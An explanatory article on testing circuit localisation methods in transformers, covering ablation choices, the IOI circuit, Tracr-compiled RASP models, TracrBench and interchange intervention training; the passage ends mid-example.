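# Transformers with planted circuits as tests of circuit localisation methods

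## Circuits, localisation methods and the missing answer key

The transformer is the neural network design behind current language models. Training sets its weights, which are millions or billions of numbers, but does not show how those numbers turn a sentence into a prediction. Mechanistic interpretability is the research field that tries to explain how. Much of its work concerns circuits, which are small sets of components inside a network that together produce one identifiable behaviour, such as choosing the right name to end a sentence. Researchers found the early circuits by hand, through long series of experiments on a single model. They now also use programs, called localisation methods, that do much of the searching. A localisation method takes a model and a task and returns either a circuit or a score for each part of the model that might belong to one.

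The hard part is checking the circuit a localisation method returns, because nobody reliably knows which parts of a natural model, meaning one trained in the ordinary way, produce the behaviour being studied. One way round this is to build a small transformer with a circuit chosen in advance and see whether the method recovers it. Anyone who builds or judges such a test needs a fairly exact definition of what counts as a part and what it means to remove one.

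### The transformer as a graph

A transformer receives text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector. Each token position then carries a running sum of vectors, called the residual stream. Components read the current sum, compute something from it and add their result without overwriting what is already there. For this reason, *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (Sawant and Krejčí, 2026) describes the stream as a shared memory.

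Two kinds of component do the adding. An attention head moves information between positions: its query and key weights determine which earlier tokens it looks at, and its value and output weights determine what it copies from them. A multilayer perceptron, or MLP, works on each position separately and transforms what it reads there. If $x_i$ is the stream entering layer $i$, and $h_{i,j}$ is head $j$ of that layer, then the stream after the heads is

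$$x_i + \sum_j h_{i,j}(x_i),$$

and the layer's MLP adds a further term of its own. After the last layer the model converts the sum into logits, one score for each possible next token. GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model from OpenAI that serves as a standard specimen in this research, has 12 layers with 12 heads and one MLP in each. That makes 144 heads and 12 MLPs.

Because the stream is a sum, the input to a component in layer 9 is the original token vectors plus the outputs of every head and MLP below it. An experimenter can change one of those outputs in the input to one later component and leave it intact for all the others. The route from one component's output to another's input is called an edge, and a computation graph represents a transformer with its components as nodes and these routes as edges. Edges can connect distant layers because an early output stays in the sum all the way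 up, so a component can affect the final answer both directly and through components in between. The number of edges grows quickly with the number of components. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) uses a graph with about 32,000 edges for GPT-2 small. The count depends on how finely the researcher divides the model, since a head can be a single node or be split into its query, key and value parts, and every token position can have its own node.

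A circuit is a sparse part of a model's computation graph that is enough to produce a specified behaviour. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (Tan, Maynard and colleagues, 2026) represents a circuit as a mask with one entry per edge. An entry of 1 keeps the edge's normal message, and an entry of 0 replaces it with the message from a different input. Localising a circuit then means finding a mask with few 1s that still lets the model do the task.

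### Taking a component out

Testing whether a circuit is enough on its own requires disabling the rest of the model. Researchers do this by ablating the other components, which means replacing their outputs with other vectors, and measuring how the model's answer changes. Deleting a component does not work well because everything downstream of it needs some vector as input.

The task most often used for this is indirect object identification (IOI). A typical prompt is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", and the correct next word is "Mary". Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, generated such prompts from 15 templates and measured GPT-2 small's logit difference, which is the logit of the correct name minus that of the repeated one. The difference averaged 3.56 across 100,000 prompts, and the correct name had the higher logit in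 99.3% of them.

An interchange intervention, also called resample ablation, replaces a component's activation on one prompt with its activation on another. For IOI, the second prompt might have the same wording but three unrelated names, so that nothing in it points to Mary. Mean ablation instead uses the component's average activation over a set of prompts, and zero ablation uses a vector of zeros.

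Wang and colleagues point out that zero is an arbitrary replacement value and that later components may depend on the average output of an earlier one as a constant offset. They also found zero ablation noisy. Replacing an activation with its mean keeps whatever is constant across the prompts and removes what varies, so the result depends on which prompts are used. Wang and colleagues averaged over the three-name prompts because an average over the IOI prompts would have preserved the fact that one name occurs twice, which is most of the information needed for the task. Conmy and colleagues prefer interchange interventions, citing an argument by Lawrence Chan and colleagues that zeros and means both push a model into states far from any that real inputs produce. An interchanged activation is one that the component does produce on some input, although mixing activations from two prompts may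 still create a combination that no single prompt would produce.

A circuit's faithfulness is how well the model still performs the task when everything outside the circuit is ablated. The score depends on the choice of ablation as well as the circuit. *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026) reports, citing work by Joseph Miller and colleagues, that changing the ablation can reverse the ranking of localisation methods. Faithfulness scores from two papers are therefore hard to compare unless both papers ablated in the same way.

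### How the localisation methods search

ACDC, the method that Conmy and colleagues introduced, does by program what researchers had done by hand. It begins with the whole graph $G$ and works backwards from the output. At each edge it substitutes the activation from the corrupted prompt and checks how much further the model's predictions move from the original ones. The distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. If $H$ is the graph so far and $H'$ is the graph without the edge, ACDC deletes the edge for good when

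$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(G\,\|\,H') - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(G\,\|\,H) < \tau.$$

A higher threshold $\tau$ gives a smaller circuit. ACDC is slow because it tests each candidate edge by direct intervention, which requires a fresh run of the model. Its result also depends on the order in which it visits the edges. Suppose a model computes the same answer along two duplicate routes, either of which suffices alone. ACDC removes the route it reaches first, because cutting it changes nothing, and then keeps the other because the answer now depends on it.

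Subnetwork Probing replaces the edge-by-edge search with optimisation. Steven Cao, Victor Sanh and Alexander Rush devised it in 2021 to look for linguistic information in language models, and Conmy and colleagues adapted it to circuits. Each node gets a mask value between 0 and 1 that blends its normal activation with the corrupted one, and gradient descent adjusts all the values together. The objective rewards matching the original predictions and penalises every node kept. At the end, the values are rounded to 0 or 1. A variant masks edges instead. The node version doesn't score individual edges, so evaluators usually count an edge as found when both of the nodes it connects are kept.

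Edge attribution patching, or EAP, estimates every edge's importance at once from gradients. For an edge from component $u$ to component $v$, Seth and colleagues give the score as

$$s(u \to v) = (x_u - x_u')^\top \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial x_v},$$

where $x_u$ and $x_u'$ are the outputs of $u$ on the clean and the corrupted prompt, and the derivative is the sensitivity of the task metric $\mathcal{L}$ to what $v$ receives. This is a straight-line guess at the effect of an intervention that nobody actually carries out. A single backward pass supplies the sensitivities for all the edges, which makes EAP vastly cheaper than ACDC on a large model.

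The estimate fails where the metric is flat at the clean prompt. With the two duplicate routes above, a small change to either one doesn't change the answer, so both can score near zero even though the model needs one of them. EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG) averages the sensitivity at $m$ points on the line from the corrupted activation to the clean one, so it can detect an effect that doesn't show up at the clean activation. This takes $m$ gradient computations instead of one.

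Edge Pruning, which Adithya Bhaskar and colleagues published in 2024, is closer to the edge version of Subnetwork Probing. It learns a sparse mask over edges by gradient descent and replaces the activations along dropped edges with those from the corrupted prompt.

Any method that scores each edge separately makes an assumption about how edges combine. Tan and colleagues work out the simplest case in which this assumption fails. They consider two edges that feed the same component, where intervening on the edges changes the component's input by small amounts $\Delta m_1$ and $\Delta m_2$. The effect of intervening on both edges minus the sum of their separate effects is approximately $\Delta m_1^\top Q\, \Delta m_2$, where $Q$ holds the second derivatives of the metric with respect to that input. When this term is large, the importance of one edge depends on whether the other is present,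 which two separate scores cannot represent.

Because the methods take different shortcuts, they will probably return different circuits for the same model. Their results also depend heavily on settings. Conmy and colleagues tested ACDC on two tiny transformers that implemented a known algorithm. It performed poorly with interchanged activations but recovered the circuit perfectly with zeros, the ablation they generally like less. They could tell which result was right because they already knew the circuit. On a natural model, they would have had two conflicting circuits and no way to tell which to believe.

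### The IOI circuit as an answer key

Faithfulness alone cannot settle such a disagreement about which components belong in a circuit. Wang and colleagues illustrate this with a model that runs two identical circuits in parallel and gives the answer if either fires. Each circuit alone is perfectly faithful, but an explanation that names only one omits half of what the model does.

Researchers have usually used circuits worked out by hand as the answer key. Conmy and colleagues had each method classify every edge of a model as inside or outside the circuit, then counted hits and false alarms against published circuits. Many later papers similarly benchmark their methods on the IOI circuit of Wang and colleagues. That circuit comes from one of the most careful hand analyses of a language model, but it is still a doubtful answer key.

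The circuit consists of 26 attention heads in seven groups. Wang and colleagues traced it backwards from the logits with path patching, an interchange intervention limited to chosen paths between components. In their account, some heads detect that a name, here John, has occurred before. Others carry that signal to the last position, where it shifts the attention of a final group, the name mover heads, away from John. The name movers then copy the remaining name to the output.

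There is good evidence that the model broadly works this way. All three name movers copy the name they attend to in more than 95% of cases, compared with less than 20% for an average head. If the model finds the answer by discarding the repeated name, an extra sentence that repeats Mary as well should make it favour the wrong name more often. Wang and colleagues tried this, and the share of prompts on which the model preferred the wrong name rose from 0.7% to 23.4%. With everything outside the 26 heads mean-ablated, the circuit kept 87% of the full model's logit difference.

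An answer key has to meet a stricter standard, however, because it must say whether each component belongs to the circuit, and some of the IOI circuit's membership is uncertain. When Wang and colleagues disabled all three name movers at once, they expected the behaviour to collapse, but the logit difference fell by only 5% because other heads, which do little of this work in a normal run, had taken over. They added eight of these heads to the circuit as backup name movers, using a 2% cut-off in effect size that they call arbitrary, and reported that the exact selection hardly changes how the circuit behaves. That is reassuring for anyone trying to understand GPT-2, but it is a problem for scoring localisation methods, because a method that omits one of the eight loses marks over a head whose membership no experiment has established.

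Two other heads in the circuit push against the correct name. They help produce the model's actual output but make its performance worse, so whether they belong depends on what one means by a circuit for the task. ACDC never recovered them when Conmy and colleagues had it preserve the logit difference, and recovered them only at very small thresholds when it preserved the full output distribution. Leaving them out is a miss when scored against the key, but one could equally say that the method and the key define the circuit differently.

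Wang and colleagues also tested whether the circuit was complete. If it is, removing the same set of heads $K$ from the circuit and from the whole model should leave the two behaving alike. The circuit passed when $K$ was chosen at random and when it was a whole group of heads. But a greedy search for the worst case found sets where the gap in logit difference reached 3.09, or 87% of the original value, so the model contains mechanisms for this task that the circuit lacks. For comparison, they built a smaller circuit with about half the heads and none of the backups. It was about as faithful as the full circuit and did about as badly under the greedy search.

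Wang and colleagues searched only among attention heads and left the MLPs running. In early checks, the model could still do the task after they removed any one MLP other than the first layer's, but not after they removed all the later ones. They left the role of the MLPs to future work, so the published circuit doesn't explain what the MLPs do.

*INTERPBENCH* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) presents a collection of test transformers with known circuits. It also measures how far the labels agree with the behaviour of GPT-2 small. Using 10,000 IOI samples, it applies interchange interventions to one component at a time and records the component's node effect, the share of input pairs on which the intervention changes the model's output. The table leaves out the first MLP.

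| Components of GPT-2 small | Mean node effect | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the published IOI circuit | 0.028 | 0.008 | 0.014 | 0.024 |
| Outside it | 0.009 | 0.007 | 0.008 | 0.008 |

On average, the circuit's components had about three times the effect of those outside it, but some components outside the circuit had larger effects than some inside. The first MLP, which is outside the circuit, had an effect of 0.999, so replacing its activation changed the output almost every time. According to Gupta and colleagues, this MLP is also outside the circuit in the answer key that Conmy and colleagues used for ACDC.

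A low effect does not show that a head does nothing, since a backup may have taken over when it was ablated. Gupta and colleagues suggest redundancy as one reason the effects are so small. The first MLP's figure of 0.999 may also be less surprising than it looks. When Wang and colleagues tested what the name movers copy, they started from the residual stream just after this MLP, which fits the idea that it helps to encode which word is at each position. Replacing that encoding would in effect give the model a different sentence. Researchers could reasonably disagree about whether this MLP is part of the IOI circuit or preparation that every task shares. An answer key with no label for the MLP cannot be used to judge whether a method that returns it has made a mistake.

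Conmy and colleagues warned that hand-found circuits probably include edges that do not matter and omit some that do. Their version of the hand-found IOI circuit has 1,041 edges. When they compared ACDC's selection of edges with this circuit over a range of thresholds, ACDC scored 0.869, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0.5 is chance. Nobody can tell how much of the missing 0.131 comes from ACDC's errors and how much from errors in the hand-found circuit. A better method could even score lower if it found real edges that the human analysts had overlooked.

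More careful work by hand would reduce the doubt but not remove it, because a model with so much redundancy may have no single correct circuit. Tan and colleagues wrote in 2026 that they knew of no established way to obtain unique or provably correct circuits for real-world transformers.

### Planting a circuit

The alternative is to first choose an algorithm and the components that will carry it out, then produce a transformer that works that way. The result is a planted circuit, and its design provides the answer key.

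A circuit can be planted by compilation or by constrained training. In compilation, a tool such as Tracr translates a short program directly into transformer weights, without training. In constrained training, the builder trains a transformer by gradient descent under a loss that ties chosen components to the steps of the algorithm. Gupta and colleagues' strict interchange intervention training (SIIT) also raises the loss whenever a component outside the planned circuit affects the output. Compilation gives a firmer guarantee about what the model computes, but most of the weights in a compiled model are zero, and it looks very little like anything that training produces. Constrained training produces weights much closer to those of a natural model, but the builder has to check afterwards that the model implements the planned circuit.

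## Compiling a program into transformer weights

A compiled model starts as a short program in a language that contains only operations a transformer can perform. This is usually RASP (Restricted Access Sequence Processing Language), which Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav introduced in *Thinking Like Transformers* (2021) so that people could reason about transformers without handling weights.

### The operations of RASP

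A RASP program handles the whole input at once. For an input of $n$ tokens, each variable is either a list of $n$ values, one per position, or an $n \times n$ table of true/false values. The program starts with the list `tokens`, which holds the input, and the list `indices`, which holds the positions 0 to $n-1$.

An elementwise operation, such as `indices + 1` or `tokens == "x"`, computes a new value at each position from values already at that position. These operations correspond to MLPs. Weiss and colleagues put no real limit on the functions they can compute, because a large enough MLP can approximate almost any function.

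A program moves information between positions with two operations, `select` and `aggregate`. The `select` operation applies a yes-or-no test to every pair of positions and stores the results in a table, with a row for each receiving position and a column for each source. For each row, `aggregate` then averages the values of a list over the columns marked yes. If the first row has a yes only in the first column, the second row in the first two, and the third row in all three, aggregating the list [10, 20, 30] gives [10, 15, 20]. Together the two operations correspond to an attention head, with the table as the attention pattern and the average as the head's output. To reverse a list of length $n$, a program selects position $n-1-i$ for each position $i$ and aggregates `tokens`.

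RASP excludes operations that a transformer cannot perform. It has no loops whose length depends on the input, because a transformer has a fixed number of layers. Each entry in a selection table can depend only on the two positions concerned. A RASP program therefore implies a number of layers and heads sufficient to run it. Weiss and colleagues released software that calculates these numbers but does not produce the weights, so they trained transformers when they needed working networks. For a program that counts how many distinct tokens share each token's frequency, they trained a transformer with two layers and two heads per layer, adding a loss that pushed its attention patterns towards the program's. It reached 99.9% accuracy with patterns much like the intended ones. This suggests that the network runs the program, but it could have learned to use those patterns in some other way.

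### From program to weights

Google DeepMind's Tracr (Lindner, Kramár et al., 2023) removes this doubt because it involves no training. It first traces the program into a graph that starts at `tokens` and `indices`, has one node for each operation and ends at the output variable.

The compiler then works out which values each variable can take, which is possible because the vocabulary and input length are finite. For example, a running fraction over at most three tokens can only be 0, 1/3, 1/2, 2/3 or 1. The compiler lists every value that occurs, and sometimes includes extra ones.

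These lists determine the layout of the residual stream. A categorical variable gets one direction for each possible value, with a 1 in the direction of its current value and 0 in the others. A numerical variable gets a single direction, and the entry there is its value. All these directions are orthogonal, and Tracr reserves them through every layer, even for a variable that only one layer uses.

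Next, Tracr translates each operation separately. An elementwise operation becomes an MLP. For categorical variables the MLP is a lookup table. For numerical ones, its first layer sorts the input into narrow ranges and its second layer gives the output for each range. A `select` and `aggregate` pair becomes an attention head, with `select` determining the query and key weights and `aggregate` the value and output weights. The combined query–key matrix is

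$$W_{QK} = \frac{1}{T}\left(\tilde{W}_{QK} + W_{\mathrm{start}}\right).$$

$\tilde{W}_{QK}$ gives a score of 1 to each pair of positions that `select` marks as true and 0 to the rest. The factor $1/T$, which is 100 by default, widens the gap between the two scores. The softmax, which turns scores into attention weights, then divides the weight almost equally among the selected positions and leaves almost none for the others.

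The term $W_{\mathrm{start}}$ is needed because a row of a RASP table may select no positions, while a head's attention weights always add up to 1. Tracr therefore puts a start marker before every input and normally gives it a score of 1/2. Any selected position scores higher than the marker, and the marker gets all the weight when no position is selected.

Tracr then assigns the pieces to layers, alternating attention and MLPs and placing each operation after those it depends on. It uses rules of thumb, so the resulting model is correct but sometimes has more layers than necessary. Finally, it combines pieces that can run in parallel, splits the attention matrices into separate query, key, value and output weights, and fills in the weights of a standard transformer. The compiled model has no layer normalisation, which most transformers use to rescale each component's input.

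Some RASP operations need two components. One is `selector_width`, which returns the number $w$ of positions selected in each row. Tracr compiles it into an attention head and an MLP. The head attends equally to the $w$ selected positions and the start marker, and outputs the share of its attention on the marker, $1/(1+w)$. The MLP then converts that share into $w$. An answer key derived from such a program has to include both components.

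Tracr supports nearly all of RASP, but a program cannot combine two selections with "and" or "or" because each attention head can apply only one query–key comparison. Lindner and colleagues rewrote a few programs to avoid this restriction and could then compile solutions to every task in the original RASP paper.

### A worked example

Their main example, `frac_prevs`, computes the fraction of tokens so far that are "x". It has three lines:

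```
is_x = (tokens == "x")
prevs = select(indices, indices, <=)
frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)
```

The compiled model's residual stream has 14 dimensions. Twelve hold each token's identity, its position and a constant 1 that components use as an offset. The other two hold `is_x` and `frac_prevs`. The model has two blocks, each with one attention head followed by one MLP.

An example input is the start marker followed by x, a, c, x. The first attention head does nothing and is there only because the architecture begins with attention, while the program's first operation needs an MLP. The first MLP reads the token directions and writes 1 into `is_x` at both x's. At each position, the second attention head then averages `is_x` over that position and all earlier ones. The last MLP does nothing, and the model reads its answer from the `frac_prevs` direction.

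| Token | Index | `is_x` | Indices selected | `frac_prevs` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| a | 1 | 0 | 0, 1 | 1/2 |
| c | 2 | 0 | 0, 1, 2 | 1/3 |
| x | 3 | 1 | 0, 1, 2, 3 | 1/2 |

In the row for "a", the scaled attention scores are 100 for indices 0 and 1, 50 for the start marker, and 0 for the two later tokens. The softmax gives indices 0 and 1 a weight of 1/2 each, and the marker's weight is smaller by a factor of about $e^{50}$. The head therefore writes $\tfrac{1}{2}\cdot 1 + \tfrac{1}{2}\cdot 0 = \tfrac{1}{2}$.

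The circuit follows directly from the program. Its nodes are the first MLP and the second attention head, along with the embeddings (the vectors that enter the stream at the bottom) and the output. Five edges connect them:

- from the token embedding to the first MLP, carrying the token's identity;
- from the first MLP to the value input of the second head, carrying `is_x`;
- from the position embedding to that head's query input;
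- from the position embedding to its key input;
- from the head to the output, carrying `frac_prevs`.

The other head, the other MLP and the remaining edges are outside the circuit. Conmy and colleagues call this program xproportion and count 10 edges, probably because they split each head into its query, key and value parts.

Even here, the weights do not match the program exactly. Because of the start-marker term, the second head's key input also reads the token-embedding direction that identifies the marker, a connection that is not in the program. This connection makes no difference in `frac_prevs`, because every position selects at least itself, so the marker never receives noticeable attention. The builder of a test has to choose and state a rule for the answer key, which would include this connection if it were based on non-zero weights but omit it if it were based on what changes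 the output.

### ACDC and Edge Pruning on compiled models

In 2023, Conmy and colleagues tested ACDC on two tiny transformers, xproportion and a three-layer compiled model that reverses a list. They measured the effect of each cut by the distance between the correct output list and the cut model's output. They made the corrupted inputs by shuffling the order of the original inputs, so that each input was paired with a different one.

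In xproportion, the selection depends only on position numbers, which are the same in every input. Replacing one input's position vectors with another's changes nothing, so the edges that carry them appear useless. Conmy and colleagues therefore randomised the position embeddings in the corrupted inputs. Without that step, ACDC missed every part of the circuit that depends on position alone.

Even with the fix, interchanged activations did not work well. The table gives ACDC's edge AUROC, the chance that it scores a random circuit edge above a random non-circuit edge. The table also includes three tasks on natural language models, where the answer key is a circuit that researchers worked out by hand. In the Greater-Than task, GPT-2 small completes phrases such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year. In the Docstring task, a four-layer model without MLPs predicts the next argument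 name in a Python function's documentation.

| Task | Model | Interchanged activations | Zeros |
|---|---|---|---|
| xproportion | compiled | 0.679 | 1.000 |
| Reverse | compiled | 0.200 | 1.000 |
| IOI | natural | 0.869 | 0.539 |
| Greater-Than | natural | 0.853 | 0.701 |
| Docstring | natural | 0.982 | 0.906 |

When activations were replaced with zeros, ACDC recovered both compiled circuits exactly, all 10 edges of one and all 15 of the other, at any threshold above zero. A score of 0.200 is far below chance, partly because Conmy and colleagues drew the curve pessimistically between the circuits a method returned, which lowers the score of a method that returns only a few different circuits.

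Zero ablation gave ACDC the better score on both compiled models and the worse score on all three natural ones. The hand-made answer keys are uncertain, and ACDC used KL divergence on the natural tasks, so the scores are not strictly comparable. Still, someone who chose ACDC's settings on compiled models would have chosen the wrong ablation for GPT-2 small. A likely reason is that zero has a clear meaning in a compiled model but not in GPT-2 small. In a compiled model, an idle component writes zeros, and the value along a variable's direction is zero when the variable is absent, so zeroing an edge removes the information it carries and does little else.

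Subnetwork Probing's edge AUROC also rose with zeros, from 0.525 to 0.829 on xproportion and from 0.193 to 0.801 on reverse. Its node scores were perfect on both tasks, so its lower edge scores probably come from the rule that counts every edge between two kept nodes as found.

Conmy and colleagues also ran ACDC with single neurons and individual dimensions of the residual stream as the units. On both programs it again returned only parts that the compiled model uses. But they ran this version in separate software and noted that their published code could not yet reproduce it.

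In *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024) tested their method on the same two programs. They also ablated with zeros, although they used interchanged activations in their experiments on GPT-2 small. Edge Pruning recovered every edge of both circuits, but they had to tune it separately for each program. For xproportion, 720 optimisation steps were enough. For reverse, they found it hard to set the strength of the sparsity penalty and used 6,000 steps with different learning rates and targets. Researchers could not check such tuning the same way on a natural model, because they would not know the correct circuit.

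ACDC and Edge Pruning both have perfect scores on the two compiled programs, which were too easy to reveal any difference between the methods. They perform very differently on GPT-2 small. On a version of IOI with many sentence templates, Bhaskar and colleagues used 200 examples to find circuits that left out about 96.6% of the edges. The KL divergence from the full model was 0.92 for ACDC's circuit and 0.25 for Edge Pruning's (lower is better).

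*Circuit Compositions* (2024) ran a third test at a finer grain, training masks over individual neurons on four compiled programs that handle sequences of four tokens: copy, reverse, swap and echo. The masks recovered all the neurons for copy, reverse and swap. The compiled echo model gave the right answer only 42% of the time. The method reproduced this model's behaviour, including its mistakes, as a localisation method should. But a compiled model can fail at its intended task if the program is wrong or the compiler mishandles it, so its builder still has to run it and check the answers.

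### TracrBench and other sources of programs

A handful of programs is too few to compare methods properly, and writing more is slow because programmers have to express familiar algorithms in unfamiliar ways in RASP. In *TracrBench*, Thurnherr and Scheurer (2024) tried to speed this up by having language models write the programs. They chose 121 tasks that operate on short lists, such as replacing each element with 0 or 1 depending on whether its position is even or odd. They then gave GPT-4 a description of each task and an explanation of RASP.

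Each program had to pass five checks:

1. It compiles and runs without errors.
2. Its outputs match those of a hand-written Python function on 1,000 test inputs.
3. It passes Tracr's built-in validator, which rejects some programs that Tracr would translate incorrectly.
4. Tracr converts it into weights without an error.
5. The resulting transformer gives the same outputs as the program on the same 1,000 inputs.

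The second check catches wrong programs and the fifth catches wrong translations, so together they should catch a model like the faulty echo. Of GPT-4's programs, 49 passed these checks and a manual review. Thurnherr and Scheurer wrote the other 72, and the collection contains 121 programs with their compiled transformers. Most programs use between 3 and 10 RASP functions, but the longest uses 43. The largest transformer has 2.7 million parameters.

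They also tested how well language models of the time could do this work, using 20 of the programs as prompt examples and the remaining 101 as test cases. The April 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo solved 57 of the 101, with up to five attempts at each. It solved 96% of the same tasks in Python, so the difficulty was mainly with RASP. It mostly solved the shorter programs, so a collection of only machine-written programs would probably have been even simpler than the published one.

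Gupta and colleagues soon reused 59 TracrBench programs as the circuits for models they produced by constrained training.

Programs and transformers can also be connected without Tracr. Lindner and colleagues point to a 2023 construction by Angeliki Giannou and colleagues that, unlike RASP, can express any computation, but it exists only as theory. Dan Friedman and colleagues worked in the opposite direction the same year. *Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks* (2024) explains that they trained a restricted kind of transformer that software can convert into a readable program. This also produces a network with a known algorithm, but gradient descent determines the algorithm, so the builder cannot decide in advance which circuit a localisation method has to find.

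### Why compiled weights make an odd test

Circuits in compiled models are easy to localise partly because the models contain little else. The `frac_prevs` model has four components, two of which do nothing, so picking two at random would find the right pair one time in six. Inspecting the weights is enough to rule out a component that writes nothing, without any intervention. Compiled models also lack backup heads like those in GPT-2 small, which take over when part of the circuit fails, and no other task uses the same components.

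Tracr models also store information in an unusual way. Gupta and colleagues note that most activations in a Tracr model are zero, like most of its weights, and that none of its features are in superposition. A network with superposition represents more features than it has dimensions, so their directions overlap. Many researchers believe this is common in natural models. In a Tracr model, each variable has its own directions, which line up with individual entries of the activation vector, so a researcher can print the vector and read off the variables. Lindner and colleagues suggest rotating the residual stream to hide this alignment, and they also tried compressing the stream into fewer dimensions by gradient descent.

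*Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers* (Thurnherr and Riesen, 2024) gives some idea of how regular the compiled weights are. Thurnherr and Riesen trained a transformer to take a compiled model's weights as input and output its RASP program. For training data, they compiled about 533,000 random programs of 5 to 12 lines and paired each program with its weights. They tested the decompiler on 1,000 further programs in two ways. In the first, it predicted each piece of the program given the correct preceding pieces. In the second, it worked from its own earlier output, as it would in real use.

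| Result on the test programs | Correct preceding pieces supplied | Building on its own output |
|---|---|---|
| Identical to the original program | about 30% | 26% |
| Same outputs as the original program | 41% | 73% |

The paper's abstract reports the best figure from each row, over 30% exact and over 70% equivalent, but no single way of running the decompiler achieved both. The 73% is probably more useful, because it comes from the realistic setting and because different programs can do the same job. But in a sample of 10,000 programs, about 60% gave the same outputs as at least one other program in the dataset, so the decompiler may often have been recovering a function it had already seen. Even so, it would be remarkable to recover a working program from a natural model's raw weights most of the time.

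Thurnherr and Scheurer acknowledge that a method might succeed on compiled weights and fail on trained ones, but they argue that a method that works on trained transformers should also work on compiled ones. On this view, TracrBench is suitable for testing finished methods but not for developing them, because a developer would end up fitting the method to the peculiarities of compiled weights. Lindner and colleagues also treat success on compiled models as a minimum requirement, but they add that some methods might rely on features that only real models have.

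ACDC's scores support not treating success on compiled models as a strict minimum requirement. With interchanged activations, ACDC agreed fairly well with the hand-made circuits for the three natural models but scored below chance on the compiled reverse program. A strict requirement would have ruled out this setting, even though it works better on GPT-2 small. When a method fails on a compiled model, the cause may be a poor match between the ablation and the way Tracr stores its variables, so the failure needs a closer look before the method is rejected.

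RASP also limits which circuits a builder can plant. Its programs give a definite output for each input, and its selections are all or nothing. The heads in the IOI circuit raise or lower the scores of competing names by varying amounts. Lindner and colleagues say that RASP cannot express this kind of computation without an extension. To plant such a circuit, a builder has to write the high-level algorithm in some other form and train a transformer to follow it.

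## Training a transformer to use a chosen circuit

Training a transformer on correct answers does not determine which circuit it learns, because many circuits can give the same answers. Planting a chosen circuit by training requires a loss that also depends on what happens inside the model. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2021) introduced such a loss, called interchange intervention training (IIT).

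They designed IIT to give networks structure that a researcher already knows to be useful, not to test localisation methods. In one of their tasks, a network receives a grid of four handwritten digits, and the top-left digit determines which of the other three it should output. Their high-level model recognises all four digits and then uses the top-left one to look up the answer. They trained an image network to organise its computation in the same way. On this task and two language tasks, IIT gave better results than using the same knowledge to create extra training examples or extra training objectives. Gupta and colleagues later adapted IIT to plant circuits in transformers.

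### Matching interventions in two models

IIT trains a network, called the low-level model, to learn an algorithm given as a small program or graph, called the high-level model. An alignment map $\Pi$ assigns each node of the high-level model to components of the low-level model. For example, the `frac_prevs` program computes the fraction of tokens so far that are "x", and the map might assign its `is_x` node to the first MLP.

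Each training step uses two inputs, a base input $b$ and a source input $s$. Both models run on $b$, except that one high-level node $V$ takes the value it would have on $s$, and so do the low-level components $\Pi(V)$. This is an interchange intervention, and researchers often call the replacement "patching". Let $H$ be the high-level model and $L$ the low-level one, and let $\mathrm{IntInv}(M, b, s, V)$ be the output of model $M$ on $b$ after patching $V$ from $s$. The IIT loss is

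$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{IIT}} = \sum_{b,s} \mathrm{Loss}\Big(\mathrm{IntInv}(H, b, s, V),\; \mathrm{IntInv}(L, b, s, \Pi(V))\Big),$$

where Loss is an ordinary measure of the difference between two outputs, such as squared error or cross-entropy. In words, patching a node of the algorithm and patching the matching part of the transformer should have the same result. If $b$ is "a, a" and $s$ is "x, x", patching `is_x` in the program changes its output from 0, 0 to 1, 1. The transformer's loss is low only if patching its first MLP makes the same change.

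Geiger and colleagues give a tiny example of a network that has the right behaviour and the wrong structure. The high-level model computes "A and B" from two nodes, one for each input. The network has two hidden units, and the alignment map assigns one to each node. With 1 for true and 0 for false, the units are

$$h_1 = 0.45A + 0.05B, \qquad h_2 = 0.05A + 0.5B,$$

and the network answers "true" when $h_1 + h_2$ is greater than 1. It is correct on all four inputs, because the sum is 1.05 when both inputs are true and at most 0.55 otherwise.

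Now let A be false and B true in the base input, and the reverse in the source input. Patching the node for A gives the high-level model a true A from the source and a true B from the base, so it answers "true". The same intervention on the network gives $h_1 = 0.45$ and $h_2 = 0.5$. Their sum is 0.95, so the network answers "false". Each unit includes a small contribution from the other unit's input, and the sum reaches the threshold only when those contributions are present.

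The two nodes and 16 ordered pairs of inputs give 32 possible interventions, and the network gets 26 of them right. Geiger and colleagues call this share, here 81.25%, the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA). A single IIT update strengthened the main connections, slightly lowered the threshold and raised the IIA to 100%. Ordinary training could not have exposed the fault directly, because no input produces both $h_1 = 0.45$ and $h_2 = 0.5$.

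The gradient of the IIT loss passes through two runs of the network. A run on $s$ with the current weights produces the patched activation, and the run on $b$ does the rest of the computation. Gradient descent therefore adjusts both the weights that produced the activation on $s$ and the weights that used it on $b$. The high-level model stays fixed and only supplies the target output.

When the IIT loss is zero, patching an aligned part of the network has the same effect on the answer as patching the corresponding node of the high-level model, for every pair of inputs. Geiger and colleagues call a high-level model that meets this condition a causal abstraction of the network. The condition can also hold when the loss is not zero. In the example, IIA reached 100% while the loss was still above zero, because the loss compares raw scores and IIA compares final answers. A builder can therefore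 stop training once IIA reaches 100%.

### Components that IIT never patches

Causal abstraction alone does not ensure that a planted circuit is the correct answer for a localisation method to find. It concerns only the components that the alignment map assigns to high-level nodes, but the remaining, off-circuit components must also have no influence on the output. IIT never patches off-circuit components, so its loss does not prevent that influence.

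Gupta and colleagues illustrate the problem with the function $f(x) = 3x + 2$ and a low-level model of three nodes, only one of which belongs to the circuit. Suppose the model's output is $n_1 + n_2 + n_3$, with

$$n_1 = 3x + 2, \qquad n_2 = x, \qquad n_3 = -x.$$

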